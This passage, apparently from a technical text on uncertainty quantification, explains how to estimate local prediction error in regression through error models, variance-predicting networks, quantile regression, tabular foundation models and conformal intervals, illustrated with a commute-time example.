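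The analyst has to estimate the probability from an estimated distribution of either the outcome or the error. Altieri and colleagues add a step that can compensate for mistakes in these distributions. They draw pairs of errors from the estimated distribution at each training input and train a small network to score the pairs, so that the average score is low where the actual error was small and high where it was large.

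The tests covered eight data sets, with ten random splits each. For power plant output, the best versions scored between 71.5% and 72.8%, depending on the threshold, while the plain estimates scored between 70.4% and 71.4%. These gains are smaller than the variation between splits. When the best versions caught 90% of the large errors, they also flagged about two thirds of the acceptable predictions. Judging by the ideal detector in the example, this may be close to the best possible with these data.

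Altieri and colleagues train the detector on the same data as the first model, so large errors are rarer in the detector's training than in use. Its estimated probabilities of a large error will therefore tend to be too low, though its ranking of predictions may be unaffected if the errors are understated to a similar degree everywhere.

### Errors with a predictable sign

If the error model predicts the signed error instead of its size, it estimates

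$$\mathbb{E}[Y-\hat f(x)\mid X=x]=\mu(x)-\hat f(x),$$

which is the model error itself. The analyst should then add the estimate to the prediction. In the earlier example, the model predicted 31.5 minutes for 6:00 drives that take 30 minutes on average. Held-out drives would show an average signed error of about −1.5 minutes, and subtracting 1.5 minutes from the prediction would reduce the typical error from 2.5 minutes to 2. Merely warning the driver of an error of 2.5 minutes would waste this information.

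A correction is itself an estimate, so when the noise is heteroscedastic, it can reduce the expected error for some inputs and increase it for others. The prediction is 1.5 minutes off the true mean at both 6:00 and 8:30, and the analyst estimates the correction for each time by averaging the errors on 20 held-out drives. At 6:00, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so the correction has a variance of 4/20 = 0.2 and lowers the expected squared error from 6.25 to 4.2. At 8:30, the noise variance is 100, so the correction has a variance of 5 and raises the expected squared error from 102.25 to 105. The 8:30 correction would help only if it were based on more than 44 drives.

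Once the regression model has been corrected, its old errors no longer describe it. The analyst should compute the corrected model's errors on cases that did not influence the correction, and train the error model on these errors.

### What a successful error model reveals

A predictable sign always points to a flaw in the first model. For yes-or-no outcomes, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove a similar result about the size of the error. A model that predicts a probability $p$ comes with an estimate of its own expected squared error, $p(1-p)$. For a 10% forecast of rain this is 0.09. With an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, the actual squared error is

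$$(y-p)^2 = p(1-p)+(1-2p)(y-p).$$

An error model has only the last term left to predict. If the forecasts match the observed frequencies within every group that the error model can distinguish, $y-p$ averages zero in each group, so the error model cannot predict the last term. Researchers call such forecasts multicalibrated.

Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 10% on days with an east wind, but it rains on 40% of them. The expected squared error on these days is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33, which an error model with access to the wind direction can learn. But the same records can be used to correct the forecast to 40%, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.24.

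The theorem measures an error model $g(x)$ by its mean squared error as a predictor of the realised loss, which is $(y-p)^2$ in this example. If $g$ is better than the model's own estimate by an amount $\alpha$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-p(1-p))\,(1-2p)\,(y-p)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha/2.$$

The first two factors together weight each case, and the inequality means that the weighted forecast errors do not average to zero. The error model thus identifies the group of inputs where the forecasts are wrong. Conversely, if some weight of this form gives a violation of size $\beta$, it yields an error model that beats the model's own estimate by at least $\beta^2$.

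When the forecast is 50%, $1-2p$ is zero and the squared error is 0.25 whether or not it rains. The error is then perfectly predictable, but it can't show whether the forecast is badly wrong.

Gollakota and colleagues checked the pattern on two data sets of bank customers, with six types of first model and four types of error model. Error models had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated first models, such as naive Bayes, but almost no advantage over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated. An error model may still outperform a well-calibrated first model if it has information the first model lacked, such as a hospital's notes on the patients whose X-rays the first model screens.

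The proof covers only binary outcomes, where the mean determines the noise. Travel times with an average of 40 minutes can have a standard deviation of 2 minutes or of 10. A model that predicts a single travel time therefore gives no estimate of its own error, and the natural baseline is the global error level. An error model can beat this baseline even if the first model predicts the true mean at every input, as in the quiet and noisy example, so in regression, success at predicting the size of errors is not evidence that the predictions are flawed.

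Part of the argument does carry over to a regression model that states a variance $v(x)$ along with its prediction, as some neural networks do. Write $e$ for the realised error. For any error model $g(x)$ that predicts $e^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(e^2-v)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(e^2-g)^2]=2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-v)(e^2-v)]-\mathbb{E}[(g-v)^2].$$

If the error model does better than the stated variance, the left side is positive, so the first term on the right must be too. The stated variances must then be wrong, on average, where the two estimates differ. The cause could be a misjudged noise level or a wrong mean, and the formula doesn't distinguish them.

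### Subtracting the noise

DEUP, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, is a method for making this distinction. Lahlou and colleagues train an error model $e(x)$ on squared errors and subtract an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise variance:

$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x).$$

The remainder $u(x)$ estimates the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean. Its main purpose is to show where more data would help. DEUP starts from actual errors, so $u(x)$ includes any bias that the models share, which disagreement among models would miss.

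The difficult part is finding $a(x)$. It is zero if the outcome has no noise, as in many simulations. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a measurement at the same input and use the variance of the results. If neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting $a(x)$ to zero and treating the predicted error as a cautious upper estimate. They recommend this particularly for ranking inputs when there is no reason to think the noise varies much.

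Heteroscedastic noise violates that condition. The 6:00 and 8:30 predictions have the same squared gap of 2.25, but their expected squared errors are 6.25 and 102.25. If $a(x)$ is set to zero, collecting new data appears far more urgent for the 8:30 drive, although a perfect model would reduce the expected squared error by only 2.25 at either time.

A small error in the noise estimate causes a similar problem. If $a(x)$ is 10% too low at both times, the remainder is 2.65 at 6:00 and 12.25 at 8:30, so most of the apparent model error at 8:30 is mislabelled noise. If $a(x)$ is 10% too high, the remainder at 8:30 is −7.75, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative. Estimating a variance with a standard error of 10% takes about 200 repeated outcomes at the same input, even if the noise is normal.

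One of the paper's experiments tested DEUP on predictions of how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other. DEUP's error estimates correlated better with the actual errors than those of several other methods and were of the right order of magnitude, while an ensemble consistently underestimated the errors. However, this experiment set $a(x)$ to zero, so it supports the error model but doesn't test the subtraction.

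### Benchmark scores and simulations

AI developers report scores on dozens of standard tests (benchmarks), and running them all can cost thousands of dollars. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces BenchPress, which predicts missing scores from known ones. The paper's table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. On known scores hidden from the method, the median absolute error was about 4.6 points.

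Zeng and Papailiopoulos then trained error models to predict how far off each predicted score would be. One version used the disagreement among several prediction methods. Another used features of the table, such as how many scores were known for the model and benchmark in question, and how closely other benchmarks tracked that benchmark. A third combined both sets of features. To keep the test fair, they trained each error model only on hidden scores from other parts of the data. When they kept only the 20% of predictions with the lowest predicted error, according to the combined version, the median error fell to 1.83 points. For the lowest 60%, it was 3.10 points.

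Some of the predictions with the lowest estimated error may also be the least useful. Scores were easier to predict on benchmarks where all models score alike, and the error model used the spread of scores as a feature. But even an accurate prediction on such a benchmark is little help in deciding which model is better.

Scheinker applied an error model to simulations of physical systems. The first model was a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise in stages. It predicts the next state of a system, such as a magnetised gas, then uses that prediction as the input for the following step, so errors accumulate. Scheinker trained one network to step both forwards and backwards in time. A perfect model would return to its starting point after equal numbers of steps forwards and back. Measuring how far the network misses that point does not require knowing the true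 later state.

The error model takes only this distance as input and predicts the logarithm of the squared error. On 50 new simulations of magnetised gas, the predicted error was within a factor of 1.14 of the actual error in 68% of cases and within a factor of 1.29 in 95%. For an error model that used only the number of steps, the 95% factor was 1.92. Discarding the fifth of predictions with the highest predicted error reduced the average error by 15%, compared with 5% when the discarded predictions were chosen by number of steps.

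Commute errors could not be predicted this precisely. With normal noise, the logarithm of a single absolute error has a standard deviation of 1.1, or a factor of 3, even if the error model predicts the noise level exactly. In the gas simulations, each error is an average over thousands of numbers, and the starting state determines the true state with no noise, so a single error is close to its expected size.

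The results were much weaker for a turbulent layer of gas, where errors differed little between simulations after the same number of steps. The round-trip distance had a correlation of only 0.11 with the actual error, and the number of steps alone predicted the error almost as well as possible. This is a mild form of the empty problem that Altieri and colleagues describe.

### Inputs unlike the past

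An error model learns how errors depended on the inputs in past data, and this relation may not hold for new inputs. If no recorded drive started between 2:00 and 5:00, a decision tree would give a 3:00 drive the error it learned for the nearest hours with data. The relation can also change at familiar inputs. If roadworks begin in June and make the 8:30 drive less predictable, an error model trained in May would still predict the old, smaller error. Retraining the first model on new data shrinks its errors near those data, so the errors recorded before retraining are too large there.

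Lahlou and colleagues address this by giving the error model features that describe how familiar an input is, including the density of the training data and the variance among models. They also deliberately create unfamiliar cases. In one experiment with an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object, they left out whole kinds during cross-fitting so that the error model could learn from errors on unknown objects. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. The improvement is modest, and it depends on the left-out kinds resembling the unfamiliar inputs that appear later.

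Scheinker's round trip responds more directly to unfamiliar inputs, because the model makes a new round trip for every simulation. Scheinker tested it on a swirling flow, the Orszag–Tang vortex, that was unlike anything in the training data. After five steps, the round-trip distance was larger than in any of the 50 ordinary simulations. The disagreement among five repeated predictions was smaller than in any of them, so by that measure the vortex would have looked like the safest case. However, the test covered only one vortex, and the round-trip distance stood out less after more steps.

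## Models that predict their own spread

Some models learn the spread of the outcomes along with the prediction, instead of relying on a separate error model trained on past errors. A single fitted model can then return "30 minutes, give or take 2" for the 6:00 drive and "48 minutes, give or take 10" for the 8:30 drive. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed the standard version for neural networks in 1994. Their network outputs a mean $\hat\mu(x)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, and treats the outcome at $x$ as normal with that mean and variance.

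### The likelihood and its gradient

Training adjusts both outputs to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one case is, up to a constant,

$$\ell=\log\hat\sigma(x)+\frac12\left(\frac{y-\hat\mu(x)}{\hat\sigma(x)}\right)^{2}.$$

Camporeale and Carè started from the same penalty, but they kept the predictions fixed. Here the mean changes during training too, in small steps proportional to the slope of the penalty. Only the squared term contains the mean, and the derivative of $(y-\hat\mu)^2$ is $-2(y-\hat\mu)$, so

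$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\hat\mu}=\frac{y-\hat\mu(x)}{\hat\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Each case pulls the predicted mean towards its outcome with a force equal to the residual divided by the predicted variance. For a residual of 6 minutes, the force is 6 if the predicted standard deviation is 1 minute and 0.67 if it is 3 minutes. With ordinary squared error, the force would be 6 either way.

This weighting is sensible if the predicted variance is the true noise variance. The average of nine measurements with a standard deviation of 3 is as precise as one measurement with a standard deviation of 1, so each of the nine should get a ninth of the weight given to the more precise measurement.

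But the network has to learn the variance at the same time. The slope of the penalty with respect to the variance is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\hat\sigma^2}=\frac{\hat\sigma^2(x)-(y-\hat\mu(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^4(x)},$$

which averages zero over a region when the predicted variance equals the mean squared residual there. That figure includes model error as well as noise. Where the network has not yet fitted the mean, the predicted variance therefore grows to cover the misfit, and this weakens the pull that would correct it. Suppose the predicted standard deviation has settled at the typical residual, which is 1 in a well-fitted region and 10 in a badly fitted one. Typical cases then pull with a force of 1 in the well-fitted region and 10/100 = 0.1 in the other. Under squared error, the badly fitted region would pull ten times harder than the well-fitted one, not ten times more weakly.

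### A sine wave that the network failed to fit

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated the failure on a problem that should be easy, fitting a sine wave of height 0.4 with constant noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but when trained on the likelihood it had still not fitted part of the wave after ten million.

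The likelihood-trained network began with roughly the best straight line and then fitted the wave slowly from the left. A flat line through a wave of this height has a root mean squared residual of 0.28. Once the network predicts a spread that large, a given residual has about 800 times less effect on the fit there than in the part where only the noise remains. Seitzer and colleagues express this as a change in sampling. By the end, it was as if training drew each case in the unfitted part with a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

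The likelihood is not wrong, since the true mean still gives the lowest penalty. The straight line persists because the errors above and below it roughly cancel, and the few small gradients that could bend it get almost no weight. Larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better.

A similar problem arose when the researchers trained networks to predict how a sliding object would move. The likelihood-trained network assigned high variances to a fraction of the cases, and these had little influence on its training. They were the most important cases to predict well because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

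### Adjusting the weight of the variance

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's penalty by its predicted variance raised to a power $\beta$:

$$\ell_\beta=\big\lfloor\hat\sigma^{2\beta}(x)\big\rfloor\;\ell.$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant when computing the slopes. Without them, the method would fail. With $\beta=1$, for instance, the variance would cancel out of the squared-residual term, and the penalty would be lowest at the same variance for every input, however large the residuals.

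With the factor held constant, the pull on the mean becomes the residual divided by $\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the original likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same updates as squared error. At 0.5, the network divides each residual by the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table compares these settings on a standard data set called energy and on the sliding object:

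| Training | Pull where the standard deviation is 3, relative to 1 | RMSE, energy | RMSE, sliding object | Log-likelihood, sliding object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ | 1/9 | 2.25 | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 1/3 | 1.12 | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
| $\beta=1$ | 1 | 1.54 | 0.0074 | 6.58 |
| Squared error, no variance | 1 | 0.92 | 0.0068 | – |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend $\beta=0.5$ as a starting point, but predicting a variance can still make the predicted mean less accurate at that setting. Across 12 standard data sets, training on squared error alone gave an RMSE statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on all 12, compared with seven for $\beta=0.5$ and five for $\beta=0$. Replacing the normal distribution with the fatter-tailed Student's t gave better likelihoods than β-NLL on most of these data sets, but usually less accurate predicted means.

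### Which remedies hold up

*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) presents a method which guarantees that adding a variance output doesn't make the predicted mean less accurate. Like $\beta=1$, the method removes the variance from the mean's updates. It also prevents the variance output from changing any layers that the two outputs share. The network therefore learns the mean exactly as it would if trained on squared error alone.

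The difference in accuracy can be large. On the naval data set, the RMSE, in standard deviations of the outcome, was 0.533 with the original likelihood, 0.159 with β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$, 0.026 with β-NLL at $\beta=1$, and 0.025 with the faithful method. In a simulation with two isolated training points, the model trained with the original likelihood treated one of them as noise instead of fitting it. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 only partly solved this, while $\beta=1$ and the faithful method fitted both points.

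The guarantee also rules out any improvement in the mean, which weighting by variance sometimes provides. In one of Stirn and colleagues' data sets, on how strongly a CRISPR system suppresses genes, β-NLL with $\beta=0.5$ had an RMSE of 0.272, against 0.279 for squared error. *Halo* (2026) reports that time series forecasts also became more accurate when the network learned the scale of the errors. By the weighting argument, this is expected when the variance mostly reflects noise.

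An accurate mean doesn't ensure a good variance either. On the Boston housing data, the faithful method had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 per case. Using the same mean with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere gave −0.97. Some of the predicted variances must have been far too small.

*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroscedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen. When the predicted mean exactly equals a training outcome, the likelihood is highest at a variance of zero, as it is when a fixed prediction is right by luck. Penalising complexity in the mean can cause the opposite failure, in which the mean is flat and the network treats all variation as noise. In the paper's experiments, small changes in the strength of such penalties moved a network abruptly from one failure to the other.

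They therefore choose the penalties on the mean and the variance together, searching along a single line of combinations. With 20 candidate values for each penalty, this means fitting 20 models instead of 400. Their method did far better than β-NLL on several data sets, but the comparison is hard to interpret. On the concrete data, β-NLL had a mean squared error of 15, whereas always predicting the average would give about 1. Those runs had evidently failed. Seitzer and colleagues obtained reasonable fits on concrete data with the same loss.

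A more recent comparison casts doubt on how common the original failure is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained large networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data. When they trained until the predicted mean stopped improving on held-out cases, all the methods, including the original likelihood, had similar errors in the predicted mean. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the held-out likelihood was best, before the mean had converged. Early stopping can't explain the sine wave result, because the network still hadn't fitted the wave after ten million updates. Network size may matter more, since a network that can fit every training case is less likely to leave a region unfitted. The analysis of weakened updates is still used, for example in *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), which applies it to data where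 some outcomes are rare.

Jordahn and colleagues found that the predicted variances shrank almost to zero. The networks often still ranked the inputs correctly by variance, so multiplying all the variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, largely corrected them. If the held-out errors are typically four times the predicted standard deviation, the analyst multiplies every standard deviation by four.

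Their own method trains the network on squared error, freezes it, and then fits the variance on held-out cases. The variance model takes values from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last, because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information that affects only the noise. For example, if roadworks made a drive less predictable without changing its average duration, the last layer might not reflect them. The method matched or beat the others on most data sets, and on one molecular property it did so with only 200 held-out cases. β-NLL did better on California house prices.

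No remedy is best everywhere, but held-out data helped every kind of network in that comparison. The faithful method or $\beta=1$ is a cautious choice when an accurate mean matters most, and $\beta=0.5$ is worth trying when the noise clearly varies.

### Predicting quantiles

A model can also describe the spread without assuming a normal distribution, by predicting quantiles. The 5% and 95% quantiles at $x$ form a 90% prediction interval, which can extend further on one side of the median than on the other. To estimate the quantile at level $\tau$, quantile regression minimises the *pinball loss*. For a predicted quantile $q$ and an outcome $y$, this is

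$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

The loss for the 90% quantile is 0.9 for each minute the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each minute it falls short. Take the five drives from earlier, which lasted 38, 44, 47, 52 and 64 minutes. The total loss is lowest at a prediction of 64, where it is 7.5. A prediction of 52 has a loss of 13.5, of which 10.8 comes from the longest drive, and a prediction of 70 has a loss of 10.5.

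The general reason is a balance of costs. Raising $q$ slightly adds $1-\tau$ for every outcome below it and saves $\tau$ for every outcome above it. For a continuous outcome, the two cancel when

$$(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{P}(Y<q)=\tau\,\mathbb{P}(Y>q),$$

which holds when a share $\tau$ of outcomes lies below $q$. With $\tau=0.5$, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, which is why minimising absolute error estimates the median.

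In quantile regression, each outcome contributes a gradient of magnitude $\tau$ or $1-\tau$ to the predicted quantile, regardless of the size of the residual or any predicted variance. This avoids the cycle in which a bad fit raises the predicted variance, which then weakens the correction to the fit. However, quantile regression doesn't give badly fitted regions more influence than well-fitted ones, whereas squared error does.

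Separately fitted quantiles can contradict each other. Suppose a model uses straight lines, with the 5% quantile at $27+2t$ minutes and the 95% quantile at $33+12t$, where $t$ is the number of hours after 6:00. The interval is plausible at 6:00 (27 to 33 minutes) and at 8:30 (32 to 63 minutes). But the lines cross at 5:24, and at 5:00 the lower limit of 25 minutes is above the upper limit of 21.

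Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, repair such crossings by replacing the predicted quantiles with the closest correctly ordered sequence and adding a tiny gap between neighbours. Here both limits would become about 23 minutes, leaving an interval too narrow to be useful. Crossing is better understood as a warning that the model has too little information at that input.

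Quantiles far from the median are also hard to estimate, because few outcomes lie beyond them. With 100 drives at 8:30 and normal noise of standard deviation 10 minutes, the standard error is about 1.3 minutes for the median, 2.1 for the 95% quantile and 3.7 for the 99% quantile. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution could calculate the 99% quantile from the mean and standard deviation, with a standard error of only 1.9 minutes. But if the noise followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the result would be about 4.4 minutes too low, and more data wouldn't remove that error.

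### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models can predict a whole distribution without the user training anything. TabPFN, the best known, is a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial data tables. Given a table of past cases and a new input, it returns a distribution for the new outcome. According to Park and colleagues, TabPFN gives probabilities for 5,000 ranges of the outcome, while TabICL, a similar model trained with the pinball loss, predicts 999 quantiles. Both can represent noise that changes with the input.

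Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, illustrate this with artificial data where outcomes form two clusters whose centres, spreads and sizes all depend on the input. TabPFN-2.5 recovered both clusters from 200 cases, while two methods designed for estimating distributions needed considerably more data. On real data, they compared foundation models with alternatives that included several models with input-dependent variance. A foundation model gave the best estimate of the distribution on 32 of 39 data sets with 50 training cases, on 36 of 39 with 1,000, and on 12 of 16 with 20,000. At the larger sizes, the foundation models' probabilities were sometimes less accurate than those of neural networks trained for the task.

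*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model ranked first among 53 methods on *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores whole predicted distributions. The model beat TabPFN-3 on 85 of 101 data sets, but the median improvement was 1.3%. These scores average over inputs, so they don't show whether the predicted spread is right in each region.

Park and colleagues could check coverage at individual inputs because they generated the data for nine problems, some with noise whose scale depended on the input. On a sine wave with skewed noise, TabPFN's regions contained 95% of outcomes only when their stated probability was about 96.8%. The researchers then gave the models only 512 of the 1,536 cases and used the other 1,024 to correct the stated probability. Averaged over the nine problems, coverage at individual inputs was closer to 95% than when the models received all 1,536 cases without correction.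 But the correction was the same for every input, so it couldn't remove the differences in coverage between inputs.

In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven foundation models on 81 real regression data sets. The 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes overall. The researchers then searched for a slice of the input space where coverage was poor and measured coverage there on fresh cases. Every model had lower coverage in this slice than overall, though the gap was small for TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo. Coverage tended to be worse on data sets with few training cases per feature. Accurate predictions were not a reliable sign of accurate coverage, and neither larger ensembles nor conformal corrections consistently closed the gap.

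TabPFN's spread also reflects more than the noise. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that it combines the variability of the outcome with uncertainty about the regression function. Results from Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, show how much that uncertainty can widen the intervals, even when the noise is constant. In one test with ten features and 100 training cases, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, in units of the outcome's standard deviation. A 95% interval for the noise alone would be 0.02 wide, but TabPFN's intervals averaged 2.27. That width was reasonable because TabPFN's RMSE was 0.51. With 400 cases, the RMSE fell to 0.10 and the average width to 0.44.

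TabPFN's spread would therefore be the wrong noise estimate to subtract in a method like DEUP, because subtracting it would also remove much of the model error.

### Inputs far from the training data

The likelihood and the pinball loss are computed only from the training cases, so far from those cases the predicted noise level depends on how the model's formula extrapolates. For example, a simple model might treat the logarithm of the standard deviation as a linear function of departure time. If it correctly gives 2 minutes at 6:00 and 10 minutes at 8:30, it also gives 95 minutes at noon and 2.5 seconds at midnight. A more flexible network may give less extreme values, but there is no more evidence for them in the training data.

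Even the right noise level would not be enough, because the predicted mean may also be far off there. Wong-Toi and colleagues state that mean and variance networks account only for noise, not for uncertainty about the model.

A network may also predict the same variance for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one. Jordahn and colleagues point out that its internal layers can compress the data so much that distances between inputs are lost. The output layer can then receive almost the same representation for both inputs. A regression network with a separate variance output also has no constraint like the one that forces a two-class classifier to be somewhat uncertain between classes, where a smooth change from one class to the other has to pass through probabilities near 50%.

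Other methods do account for distance from the training data. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs have correlated outcomes, so its variance is larger far from the training data even when it assumes constant noise. An ensemble of mean and variance networks can add the disagreement among its members to the predicted noise. TabPFN's spread can widen too, but by how much depends on the artificial tables it was trained on. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that TabPFN's probabilities are reliable only if those tables adequately capture the structure of the user's data. Far from the recorded cases, the user has no outcomes to check this against.

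## Turning a local error estimate into an interval

Neighbours' errors, error models and predicted variances can each supply a *local error scale* $s(x)$, an estimate of the typical size of the error at input $x$. If the errors are normal and the scale is their exact standard deviation, an interval of 1.64 scales on either side of the prediction contains 90% of outcomes. An analyst can rarely be sure of either condition, but split conformal prediction can replace the 1.64 with a multiplier calculated from held-out data. The intervals still vary in width and keep their marginal coverage guarantee.

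### One multiplier for all inputs

*Normalised conformal prediction* works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Fit the model $\hat f$ and the scale $s$ on the training part only.
3. For each of the $m$ held-out cases, compute the standardised error $|Y_i-\hat f(X_i)|/s(X_i)$.
4. Sort these and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Call it $q$.
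5. For a new input $x$, report the interval from $\hat f(x)-q\,s(x)$ to $\hat f(x)+q\,s(x)$.

The proof of marginal coverage is the same as for a single width. It requires only that the held-out cases had no influence on the model or the scale, so even a useless scale gives at least 90% coverage on average.

In the running example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 minute at 90% of inputs and 3 minutes at the other 10%. If the scale equals these standard deviations, every standardised error comes from the same normal distribution, and with plenty of data the multiplier is 1.64. The half-widths are therefore 1.64 minutes at quiet inputs and 4.93 minutes at noisy ones, and both groups have 90% coverage.

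Dewolf and colleagues give a condition under which this works at every input. Suppose that outcomes follow

$$Y=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution at every input. If the prediction is $\mu(x)$ and the scale is $\sigma(x)$, the standardised error is $|\varepsilon|$, and the coverage at $x$ is $\mathbb{P}(|\varepsilon|\le q)$. This probability doesn't depend on $x$, so coverage is the same everywhere, whatever the stated probability. The noise can have any shape, even a skewed one, as long as the shape doesn't change with the input.

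The scale only needs to be right up to a constant factor. Doubling it from 1 and 3 minutes to 2 and 6 halves all the standardised errors, so the multiplier falls to 0.82 and the intervals stay the same. An analyst can therefore use an error model that predicts the mean or median absolute error without converting its output to a standard deviation.

The condition still holds if the prediction is off by a constant multiple of the scale, but not if it is off by a constant number of minutes. The commute model is 1.5 minutes off the true mean at both 6:00 and 8:30, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2 minutes at 6:00 and 10 minutes at 8:30. If the driver leaves equally often at both times and the scale is the standard deviation of the noise alone, 90% intervals cover about 86% of drives at 6:00 and 94% at 8:30. If the scale is the square root of the expected squared error, which is 2.5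 minutes at 6:00 and 10.1 minutes at 8:30, coverage is within 0.2 percentage points of 90% at both times. The scale used to set intervals should therefore estimate the whole pointwise error.

### When only the shape changes

Suppose the noise is normal at half of the inputs and follows the Laplace distribution at the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 minute everywhere. A scale of 1 minute is then correct at every input, but the standardised errors have two different distributions.

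At 90%, the difference hardly matters. The normal interval of 1.64 minutes on either side also covers 90.2% of the Laplace errors, so checking only the 90% intervals reveals little about the 99% ones. The normal 99% interval, at 2.58 minutes on either side, misses 2.6% of Laplace errors instead of 1%, and the normal 50% interval covers 61% of them. Calibrating the 99% interval on the mixture gives a half-width of 2.91 minutes, which misses 0.4% of normal errors and 1.6% of Laplace errors.

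Skewed noise can put all the misses on one side of a symmetric interval. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1 minute, an interval of 1.64 minutes on either side of the mean covers 93% of them. The other 7% are all above the upper limit, so a driver who assumes half the misses are early arrivals will be late more often than expected.

### The right average from the wrong scale

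Calibration chooses one multiplier, which can correct the overall size of the scale but not its pattern. In the running example, all of the following scales give exactly 90% marginal coverage:

| Scale at quiet and noisy inputs | Multiplier | Half-widths | Coverage at quiet inputs | Coverage at noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 1.64 | 1.64 and 4.93 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.73 | 1.73 and 3.46 | 92% | 75% |
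| 1 and 1 (single width) | 1.93 | 1.93 and 1.93 | 95% | 48% |
| 3 and 1 (reversed) | 0.76 | 2.29 and 0.76 | 98% | 20% |

The reversed scale is worse than no scale because it makes the intervals widest where the predictions are best. Someone who took a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would trust the worst predictions, and the overall coverage rate would not reveal the problem.

Dewolf and colleagues simulated a milder mistake in the variance estimate. They generated normal outcomes whose standard deviation was a tenth of their mean and divided the inputs into three equal classes by variance. Single-width 90% intervals covered 95.1%, 90.4% and 85.6% of outcomes in the low-, medium- and high-variance classes. Normalised intervals using the true standard deviation covered 90.5%, 90.2% and 89.8%. They then distorted the variance estimate so that low-noise inputs could appear as noisy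 as the noisiest ones, an error they had often seen in fitted models. Coverage of the normalised intervals changed to 88.6%, 89.7% and 93.1%, although marginal coverage was still 90.5%.

The same distortion left the single-width intervals unchanged but made their coverage look better, at 90.5% in every class. The classes were now based on the distorted variance, so two of them mixed quiet and noisy inputs, and the overcoverage at quiet inputs cancelled the undercoverage at noisy ones.

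Calibration can even make coverage worse where it was already too low. In *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a given outcome of a particle collision is. Calculating an amplitude directly can take minutes or hours, while the network takes microseconds. The true amplitude has no noise, so any error is model error.

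One network predicted a mean and a standard deviation for each particle collision. Its 68% intervals were far too wide for the many collisions with low invariant mass (a measure of the energy of the particles produced) and too narrow for the few with high mass. Since most held-out cases had low mass, calibration shrank all the intervals. This corrected the coverage at low mass but lowered the already low coverage at high mass. Neither dividing the errors by the predicted standard deviation nor calibrating predicted quantiles prevented this.

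Their remedy, FALCON, corrects the scale before the final calibration. They calculated 100 new true amplitudes in each of ten windows along the mass axis and found the multiplier that would give 68% coverage in each window. They then joined the ten multipliers with straight lines and multiplied the original scale by the resulting curve. Finally, they calibrated the new scale on the same 5,000 held-out cases as the other methods, which restores the marginal guarantee. Coverage was close to 68% at all masses with enough cases to measure it.

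The correction depends on mass but not on the scattering angle, and a version with windows in both did worse. It also relies on physicists being able to calculate new true values wherever they need them, which is unusual. A hospital, for example, can't find 100 more patients of a rare type on demand.

### Separate calibration for each group

Analysts who know which groups matter can give each group its own multiplier. *Mondrian conformal prediction* divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and applies steps 3 to 5 within each one. The guarantee then holds in every group, even if the scale is poor. With 1,000 held-out cases from the running example, the 900 quiet cases determine the intervals for quiet cases, and the 100 noisy cases determine the intervals for noisy ones. Both groups have at least 90% coverage, even with a constant scale.

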